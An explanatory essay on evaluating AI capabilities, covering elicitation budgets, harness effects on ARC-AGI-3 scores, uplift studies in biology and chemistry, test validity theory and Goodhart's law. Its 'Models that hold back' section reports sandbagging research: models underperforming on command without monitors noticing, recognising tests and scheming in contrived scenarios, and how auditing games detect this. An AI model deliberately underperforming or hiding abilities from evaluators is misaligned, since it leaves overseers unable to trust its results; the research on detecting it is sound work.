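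Testers can check whether their budget was large enough by looking at the slope of the score near the limit. If y(B) is the score at budget B, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat a value below 1 as a plateau. If the score is still climbing, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

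A plateau is better evidence of a real limit, but it isn't proof, because a time limit or a cap on steps can also flatten the curve. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens wouldn't have helped in that set-up, though better tools or a different way of organising the search might have.

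The study's main scores gave a model credit for its best submission in a run, even if it had no feedback and later replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. Someone who can't tell which of a model's answers is correct would get less help from it than the main results suggest.

METR notes in a review of capability metrics that evaluators may keep the budget low so that the best models don't all score near the top. That is fine for ranking models, but a low score under such a limit can't support a claim that a model lacks a capability. Readers often can't tell whether a score was limited this way. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 earlier sources for the benchmarks in their main experiment, and 42 of them gave no token budget.

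### What the harness contributes

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day in September 2026. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it gets long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but that explains very little of the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At the "max" setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with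 reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter run reached 96.7%.

The better result also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100, so more computation would have been the wrong way to fix much of the shortfall.

OpenAI had already found the likely cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

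ARC Prize reports scores from both harnesses and treats them as evidence on different questions. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. The higher score is the relevant one for a claim that a model can't do something, because an attacker can use the better harness.

Mixing the two kinds of score leads to bad comparisons. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The outlet had earlier made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

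A near-perfect score is limited evidence of a model's abilities too. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own code, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### Models that hold back

Better tools and bigger budgets don't make a test reliable if the model is deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that frontier models already had many of the necessary abilities. They could behave differently under evaluation, imitate weaker systems and, in contrived scenarios, scheme to reach a goal. Astra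 has since underperformed when told to, without OpenAI's monitors noticing. This evidence shows that models can hide an ability, but not that they do so unprompted in real tests of dangerous capabilities.

AISI and its collaborators tested whether evaluators could detect a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. One team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys that kept their full performance. A second team had to work out which were which. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the exercise covered ten detection methods.

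Prompting the models to do their best was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

Whether a low score came from sandbagging or poor elicitation matters for catching a deceptive model, but much less for claiming that a model lacks a capability. If a little training raises the score, evaluators should use the higher score in either case. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train models in this way on tasks like those in the test. The method needs a correct demonstration, which may be hard to supply for tasks that no human expert can do. It might also work less well on a model that learned to sandbag by itself than on models that researchers trained to do it.

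A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise them first. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The internal activity therefore contains some information about whether the model is being tested, although a classifier scoring 0.7 still makes many errors.

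Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

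A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it notices that a simulation has no real consequences. This is mainly a problem for propensity tests, and it has led one outside evaluator to decline to assess the alignment of a frontier model.

Capability tests are harder to fool in this way, because a model would have to recognise the test, have some reason to fail and then fail every time, since one success would reveal the ability. Sandbagging is still possible, though. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

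### Whether strong elicitation exaggerates the risk

These precautions all raise scores. Evaluators remove the safeguards, use tens of millions of tokens, tell the model when it is wrong and count its best answer. Most users do none of this, so the results may overstate the risk from ordinary use.

A capability test measures what a model can do, and its score is not an estimate of risk. The people most likely to cause serious harm will choose their own set-up, and the set-ups that raise scores can be inexpensive or already in use. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The harness settings that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 were the ones OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the lower score came from the unrealistic set-up.

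Telling a model during a test whether each answer is correct makes sense when an attacker could find out anyway, for instance by running an exploit to see if it works. It makes less sense for open-ended expert work, where nobody can check an answer quickly, so a test with instant feedback could overstate what a real user would achieve. A test with full elicitation is also a poor guide to what an unskilled person could do with an ordinary chat window.

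Reporting results at several budgets deals with much of this. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at low budgets show what people with few resources could get from a model, and results at high budgets show what a well-funded group could get. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer worried about amateurs and one worried about hostile states could reasonably act on different results.

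Cost per success makes the difference easier to judge. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the study, proposes calculating it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each run costs $10 and one in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average. A criminal who expected a large ransom would still pay that, though someone who was merely curious would not.

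## Usefulness and truth in evaluation

In evaluation, being right is different from being useful, both for a model's answers and for test scores. An answer can be true without helping anyone, or help someone without being entirely true. For example, a criminal who pays for a hundred runs and gets one working exploit may think the money well spent, even though the model was wrong the other 99 times. Similarly, a test score can reflect a real capability and still be a poor basis for the decision a developer has to make.

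### True answers and helpful answers

Suppose a mathematician asks a model for help with a conjecture and gets a correct proof of a different theorem that nobody needs. Proof-checking software can confirm every step, but the proof doesn't help the mathematician. Similarly, code can pass every test even though the project's maintainers don't want it.

A proof that nobody needs is still good evidence of capability, because a model that can prove one hard theorem can probably prove others that people do need. GPT-6 Astra's exploits for known software flaws are similar evidence. An attacker gains little from a flaw that the maintainers have already repaired, but the same skill applies to flaws they haven't found. Capability tests can therefore use tasks whose results aren't useful.

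Readers can also prefer an answer that is false. Arenas, which are websites that show a user two anonymous answers and ask which is better, collect such preferences on a large scale. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, fits its votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two models of equal strength each win half of their contests against each other. A model can gain strength by being right more often or by writing answers that look better, and a false answer counts as a win if most readers prefer it.

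Analysts can correct for some of this by adding a term for a measured difference between the two answers, such as their length. If greater length adds a hypothetical 0.4 to the difference in strength, the longer of two answers from equally strong models wins about 60% of the votes. The added term separates this effect from everything else. However, analysts can't add a term for truth until someone has checked the answers.

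*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies this kind of correction to Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, using about 137,000 votes on 116 models. It treats the rankings as measures of preference rather than direct measures of factual accuracy or technical capability. It also compares the corrected rankings with outside leaderboards, because removing the effects of presentation doesn't necessarily bring a ranking closer to independent measures of capability. The correction is difficult because longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text.

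Votes contain some information about quality. In one contest in *Search Arena*, the user rejected an answer to a sports question that relied on Wikipedia and preferred one that cited more up-to-date sports news. When three experts reviewed a sample of 100 votes, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A 68% rate would result if users shared the experts' judgement in 36% of cases and voted at random in the rest.

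*SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, reports more favourable results. Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of 133 votes from the research community and judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but ambiguous, and 9.0% incorrect. They were assessing their own platform, though, and a vote can be reasonable even when both answers contain errors. Both checks compare one person's judgement with another's, so they can miss a falsehood that convinces both users and experts.

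Preference is the right thing to measure when a developer wants to know whether customers will like a product, but it is much less relevant to dangerous capabilities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. Someone planning an attack is not a typical user and will find out whether the answer works.

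### Why misuse tests have to measure uplift

An instruction can be partly wrong and still help an attacker. Suppose a model writes an attack script that stops with an error message because one line is wrong. The attacker pastes the message back to the model and gets a corrected line. A grader who marks only the first version gives the model no credit, although the attacker ends up with a working tool.

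The same answers are far more useful to someone who can spot and repair the model's mistakes than to someone who can't. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the user can't spot the mistakes, the chance that the whole plan is correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the user notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 82% of the time.

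How quickly a mistake becomes visible matters too. Faulty code often fails within seconds, but a mistake in a laboratory step may not show up for weeks, and even then a novice may not know which step went wrong.

Uplift takes all of this into account because it measures what people achieve:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the other means available)

The table compares three invented models, each of which helps novices with the same difficult task.

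| Model | Questions answered correctly | Success with web search alone | Success with the model | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 21% | 1 |
| B | 70% | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| C | 70% | 20% | 12% | −8 |

Model A is the most accurate, but a novice could easily have found its correct answers online. Model B makes more mistakes but supplies the one piece of advice that novices usually lack. Model C is as accurate as B, but its wrong answers are so convincing that people abandon methods that would have worked. A developer that looked only at accuracy would restrict A first and treat B and C alike.

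Accuracy scores do not measure how much a model would help people in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but nobody can calculate from that score how many more novices would complete a laboratory procedure with the model's help.

Accuracy tests are still worth running because they are cheap and easy to repeat. A sharp rise in scores on questions about a known bottleneck is a good reason to fund an uplift study. A low score is less reassuring, since a model can be wrong fairly often and still help its users.

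Uplift also depends on what counts as "other means". Suppose five successive models each raise novices' success by 4 percentage points, and testers always include the previous model in the comparison group. Testers then measure an uplift of 4 points each time, which may look tolerable, although the series has raised success by 20 points. Comparison with the previous model shows what one release adds, but testers need a fixed baseline from before the series began to judge how much AI has changed the danger.

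### What it means for a test to be valid

A test score can also be true without being useful if it doesn't reflect the attribute testers want to measure. Testers call this attribute a construct, and the degree to which a score reflects it is construct validity. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and found that construct validity was a recurring problem. They cite work showing that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could report better "safety" when its model had only become more capable.

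Psychologists and educational testers have argued for decades about what makes a test valid. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. By this definition, a cybersecurity test is valid if cyber ability exists and causes models that have more of it to score higher.

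In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh define a test as valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. They distinguish validity from validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. A test can be valid before anyone has evidence that it is, just as a statement can be true before anyone has verified it.

In 1989, the American psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity much more broadly, as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores (quoted by Cizek in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*). He later described validity, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, as a unified concept that covers both the meaning of scores and the social values involved in using them. The 2014 edition of the American professional standards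 for testing is close to this position. It applies validity to interpretations of scores for proposed uses, and explicitly not to the test itself.

Michael Kane turned this approach into a working method. The tester states every assumption that links the score to the decision, then checks the ones that matter most. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) describes Kane's example of an algebra test that places college students in either calculus or a remedial course. Using the test this way assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the relevant algebra, and that the remedial course teaches it. It also assumes that students with high scores wouldn't benefit from the remedial course too, since otherwise there would be no reason to sort students.

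A capability threshold similarly sorts models into those that get ordinary safeguards and those that get stronger ones. This decision assumes that attackers need the tested skill, that the tasks represent it well, and that the stronger safeguards work. It also assumes, as a counterpart to Kane's last assumption, that stronger safeguards wouldn't help enough on models below the threshold to justify their cost. Better test questions can't establish the last two assumptions, because both are about the safeguards.

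### Objections and replies

Phlogiston is the best-known difficulty for Kane's and Messick's theories of validity. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released this substance and that they could measure it. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) points out that they had strong evidence for this. If validity depends on evidence, their interpretations were valid, even though phlogiston doesn't exist and nobody can have measured it. *The end of construct validity* adds that, on such a theory, even the interpretation that a test measures nothing could have high construct validity if the evidence supported it.

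Capability evaluators face the same problem whenever they infer that a model can't do something. Someone who took GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 as the limit of its ability would have been wrong, even though the test was official and the harness was standard. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2020) suggests answering the objection by reading Messick's definition as an account of validation, of when people are justified in trusting a measurement. On this reading the phlogiston case is not a paradox, because people can be justified in trusting a measurement and still be mistaken.

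Cizek argues instead that Messick combined two questions that need separate evidence: what the scores mean, and whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. An end-of-course biology test may measure knowledge of biology well, but that doesn't settle whether a school should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail it. Likewise, evidence that the diploma rule keeps pupils in school wouldn't show that the test measures knowledge of biology. Cizek concludes that the scores must have a valid meaning for their use to be justified, but that this is never sufficient.

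Shepard replies that testers can't establish what a score means without knowing its use. A reading test that covers only phonics and vocabulary is not a valid measure of reading in a study of whether phonics-only teaching works, because it leaves out comprehension. She also argues that the public takes "valid" to mean fit for purpose. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests without evidence that they related to job performance, and required tests to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

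The narrow definition has trouble with scores that have several causes. Shepard asks whether an intelligence test is still valid if practice on similar questions also raises scores. Borsboom and colleagues' two conditions can still hold, because intelligence causes some of the differences in scores. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent of practice is training on similar tasks.

Larroulet Philippi takes this further with a deliberately absurd case. Suppose intelligence slightly raises income, and income affects how often people travel for leisure. If any causal link between an attribute and the scores makes a test valid, a survey of leisure travel is a valid intelligence test. But hardly any test in the social sciences is valid if the attribute must be the only cause of the scores.

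Borsboom and colleagues can reply that the travel survey is valid but poor, because validity is only one of the qualities a good test needs. In *The importance of ideas*, Newton notes that they accept this, though he thinks a test that is valid but useless for measuring sounds like a contradiction. Larroulet Philippi answers that people use the word "valid" to approve a test for use, so the narrow meaning is likely to confuse people. He also argues that even a test's overall quality depends on what it is used for.

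His argument concerns two properties of a test. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases it detects, and specificity is the share of negative cases it clears. A common measure of causal strength combines them:

causal strength = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Two tests can have the same causal strength but suit different decisions. The table shows this with two invented tests for a dangerous capability. As in the earlier example about testing before release, an undetected dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and strong safeguards cost 5 units for each model that gets them.

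| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (dangerous models flagged) | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity (harmless models cleared) | 60% | 95% |
| Causal strength | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average loss if one model in ten is dangerous | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Average loss if one model in a hundred is dangerous | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Test A is better when dangerous models are common, because missing one causes a large loss, but Test B is better when they are rare, because A then restricts many harmless models. In that case A is even worse than no test, since releasing every model with ordinary safeguards would cause an average loss of only 1 unit. Which test is better therefore depends on the decision and the base rate.

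Borsboom and colleagues concede that whether a test measures something depends on what "measures" means, and theories of measurement disagree about that. One theory requires the numbers to preserve the observed relations between people. IQ scores don't do this, because people with different patterns of answers can get the same total. Under another theory, every test perfectly measures its own "true score", the average a person would get over many sittings, so every test is valid for something. Logic and evidence don't force a choice between these theories, so Borsboom and colleagues conclude, to their own surprise, that validity involves norms and values after all.

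The dispute matters less for release decisions than it may seem, because both sides accept that a score has to reflect the capability and that this alone doesn't justify acting on the score. The narrow definition is useful because it keeps evaluators from assuming that a well-documented test is correct. The broader one requires them to state what the score is for, which many uses of AI benchmarks get wrong.

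### Compass and certificate

*Compass and certificate* (Koyejo, 2026) compares the two main uses of benchmarks to a compass and a certificate. A benchmark used as a compass shows whether one model is better than another, or whether a change in training has helped. One used as a certificate supports the claim that a system is good enough, or safe enough, for a particular purpose. Both uses require the scores to be in the right order, but a certificate also requires their absolute values to be accurate.

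The distinction resembles an older one from the evaluation of educational programmes. In 1967, the philosopher Michael Scriven separated formative evaluation, used to improve something during development, from summative evaluation, used to judge the finished product. Koyejo treats the compass as everyday formative evaluation and the certificate as summative evaluation at its most demanding.

The best evidence that a benchmark can rank models reliably without predicting their accuracy on new data comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. Critics suspected that so much reuse had made the scores meaningless. Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for the same task. Koyejo reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points,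 but the models ranked in almost the same order.

The size of the fall depended on choices unrelated to the models, namely how the researchers picked the new pictures and scored the answers. On one version of the new set, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a model's five best guesses. The eleven leading models then lost less than one point each, and none moved by more than one place. The ranking was stable in both cases.

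Koyejo warns against treating this as a general law. The retest used a new, harder sample of the same task, so it doesn't show that rankings stay the same when there is contamination or when one developer trains for the test much more than another. Saturation causes a different problem, because a test can't rank models that all score near the top.

People who use benchmarks seem to know the difference. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025), in which academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, but people working on products and policy often judged them inadequate for substantive decisions. EU lawmakers have nevertheless given benchmarks a role in such decisions. According to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks are meant to inform the AI Act's accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and to help decide which general-purpose models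 pose systemic risk.

Mistakes also affect different people. A developer that misreads an evaluation used as a compass wastes some training, while one that relies on a bad certificate may release a system that harms people who had no part in the test. Koyejo adds that a company choosing software can run a pilot first, while a regulator often needs evidence before the system is in use.

### The validity a release decision needs

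A test that ranks models correctly can still lead to a bad release decision. In an invented example, three models have true capability levels of 50, 62 and 70, and the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards is 60. Weak elicitation lowers every score by 12 points, to 38, 50 and 58. All three models then score below the threshold, so the developer could release the second and third without the safeguards they need.

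| Model | True level | Measured score | Needs stronger safeguards | Gets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 38 | No | No |
| B | 62 | 50 | Yes | No |
| C | 70 | 58 | Yes | No |

The scores put the models in the correct order, with the correct gaps between them, so a researcher who wanted to know whether C had improved on B would get the right answer. But all three scores are below 60, so the developer releases B and C with safeguards that are too weak.

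If the developer knew about the error, it could lower the threshold to 48 and get all three decisions right. That works only if the error is the same for every model. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more from a larger token budget, so a tight budget would lower their scores more. Suppose the test underestimates A by 12 points, B by 14 and C by 24. The scores are then 38, 48 and 46, so C falls below the new threshold and ranks below B, although it is the most capable of the three.

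A release decision therefore needs evidence that the evaluation score is accurate. The score has to result from the capability being tested, and it has to place the model on the correct side of the threshold. Since the aim is to prevent harm to people, the developer also needs evidence that the threshold corresponds to real uplift, meaning an actual increase in what people can do with the model's help. Even a comparison with an older model judged safe works only if someone assessed the older model's capability correctly.

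Precision matters most near the threshold. Shepard makes this point about tests that place pupils, which need more precision at the pass mark than elsewhere. For a test of n independent tasks with a success rate of p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a score of 60%, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish a model at 55% from one at 65%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 tasks. But more tasks reduce only the random error. With the same weak elicitation, the score on 1,000 tasks would still be 12 points too low, and the smaller margin might give the developer false confidence.

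### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A simple equation shows why:

score = capability + test-specific skill + luck

When nobody is trying to raise the score, differences in scores may come mostly from differences in capability. Once money or permission depends on the score, developers look for the easiest way to change it, which may be through the other two terms. Capability still causes part of the score, so the test remains valid under the loosest reading of Borsboom's two conditions, but it becomes steadily less useful.

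Schools provide some of the best-documented cases. Shepard cites research on high-stakes tests showing that teachers moved time to the tested subjects and had pupils practise the question format. Scores rose more than the pupils' learning did.

AI developers can raise a model's score through luck as well as practice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that the arena sampled closed models more often and removed fewer of them, which gave the developers of those models more data they could use to fit their models to the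 arena.

Developers want high scores on a leaderboard, but when a high score would bring restrictions or delay, they have a reason to want a low one, and Goodhart's law works in the opposite direction. A developer can put little effort into elicitation, choose tasks the model does badly on, or train the model to fail at the kinds of question the test uses while leaving related abilities intact. This can happen without the model sandbagging on its own initiative, and even without deliberate deceit by the staff. A team that tries several reasonable set-ups and reports the least alarming result makes the same error as the company with ten variants.

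A fresh set of tasks, like the one in the ImageNet retest, can reveal both kinds of distortion. Testers have to run several models on it, because the new set may be harder or easier than the old one. If every model's score changes by about the same amount, the likely cause is the tasks' difficulty. If one model's score drops much more than the others' on a new leaderboard test, that model has probably been fitted to the old one. On a test for a dangerous capability, testers should worry about a model that does unexpectedly well on the new tasks, because its earlier low score may have led the developer to release it with too little protection.

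## What makes a domain tractable to test

Fresh tasks are cheap to make in some domains and very expensive in others. A new hacking puzzle needs a few computers and a hidden string, while a new test of laboratory skill needs a laboratory, volunteers and months of work. A domain is tractable to test, meaning that evaluators can get trustworthy results at a reasonable cost, when it meets six conditions:

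1. Testers can state exactly what counts as success.
2. A checker can decide cheaply whether the model succeeded.
3. Testers can run the task without causing the harm they are worried about.
4. The tasks are a fair sample of the real activity.
5. Human performance on the same tasks provides a scale.
6. The step from a score to real harm is short.

### Why each condition matters

A success criterion is exact if any two graders would reach the same verdict. Recovering an administrator's password meets this standard, but graders can easily disagree about whether an answer is "dangerous".

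Some outcomes are unambiguous but slow to check. Cells in a dish are either alive or dead, for example, but someone has to grow them to find out. This delay matters because it takes about 300 failures in a row to show that a model's success rate is below 1%. A laboratory could need months to make 300 attempts at growing cells, while a computer can check 300 passwords in moments.

Testers usually avoid causing harm by using a stand-in, such as a simulated network or a harmless virus. This may make the test less realistic.

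No test covers everything people do in a domain. *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account of how one chemistry benchmark came about, describes how hard it is to choose which tasks to prioritise. The omitted tasks can matter more than the score. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the two tested stages but only 10% of the time at each of the two untested ones. It would complete the whole attack in 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.8%, of attempts.

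Human results on the same test show whether a model's score is high or low. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher than human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but its score would look mediocre without that comparison.

The last condition is that little else has to happen between the model's success in a test and real harm. An exploit that works in a test may work on the same software elsewhere within minutes, but correct advice about a virus does no harm until somebody has obtained the materials, done the laboratory work and released the virus.

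The table gives rough ratings for seven domains, based on the kinds of test that evaluators commonly use.

| Domain | Exact success | Cheap checker | Safe to run | Realistic tasks | Human scale | Short step to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | With isolation | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Coding | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Mathematics | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
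| Biology | Yes | Only for written questions | With harmless substitutes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Chemistry | Partly | Only for questions with fixed answers | With harmless substitutes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Persuasion | Yes | Partly | Yes, with consent | Partly | Yes | No |
| Alignment | No | No | With isolation | No | No | Partly |

No domain meets all six conditions. Cybersecurity comes closest, although the break-in at Hugging Face shows that a test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. Mathematics is easy to check and safe to test, but proofs are harmless, so a high score matters mainly as evidence of general reasoning ability. Persuasion tests allow an excellent comparison with people, but it is hard to say what a persuasive conversation leads to.

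### Biology

Written biology questions are easy to mark, but the worry is what people could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

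The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

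The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that makes cells glow green. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded.

With so few successes, the result is compatible with a wide range of effects. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

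Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

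In the chat logs, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, which helps explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

A developer can't repeat this trial for every release. It took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its launch, which came only 75 days after the first release of GPT-6 Astra.

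A trial with enough participants would be slower still. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 participants per group, more than three times the size of the groups in this trial. Each repetition would also need new volunteers, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices.

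Studies done on a computer are faster, and their results are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on tasks that included writing code and troubleshooting virology problems. The reported 4.16-fold improvement is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself a little more than tripled. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. But on a virology test that required long answers, they did no better than novices without models.

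The two trials used different tasks and measures, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a large gain on computer-based tasks can become a small one in the lab. Some of the loss occurs before any lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a novice.

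Written biology tests are also becoming less informative. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. They found that many tasks no longer provide any information about new models. A harder group of tasks is still informative, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

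### Chemistry

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in a single category and uses biological evaluations as the indicator for both, because biological threats could be more severe. This saves effort, but it could miss a model that improved faster at chemistry than at biology.

The easiest chemistry tests to run use multiple-choice questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 questions with four options each. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The report acknowledges that such scores don't directly establish how useful a model would be for chemical misuse. Public questions can also end up in training data.

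Scale AI kept DualChem's data private to avoid that problem. It developed the benchmark with CAISSI, which chose chemistry as the subject, and released it in October 2026. Experts selected the 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful substance or a harmful one.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, and on average they answered about half the questions correctly, according to FedScoop. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. The researchers expected models to refuse most often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. DualChem therefore tests both knowledge and caution, and a developer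 would respond differently to a bad result on each.

A score on such questions is hard to interpret without knowing how chemists would score. ChemBench, an earlier benchmark of more than 2,700 questions, compared 31 models with 19 human specialists. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored twice as high as the best specialist. But the models struggled with questions on chemical safety and analytical chemistry, so a high average didn't mean they could do everything a chemist does.

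Questions with fixed answers also leave out the help that would matter most to an attacker, such as a long plan or a series of corrections. Experts can judge such help, but they are slow and expensive. *SciHazard* (2026) argues that the automated judges evaluators use instead lack specialist knowledge and rely on superficial features of an answer. It proposes a judge that looks up relevant information first, and reports closer agreement with experts. Using an automated judge makes checking cheaper, but testers then have to establish that the judge is reliable.

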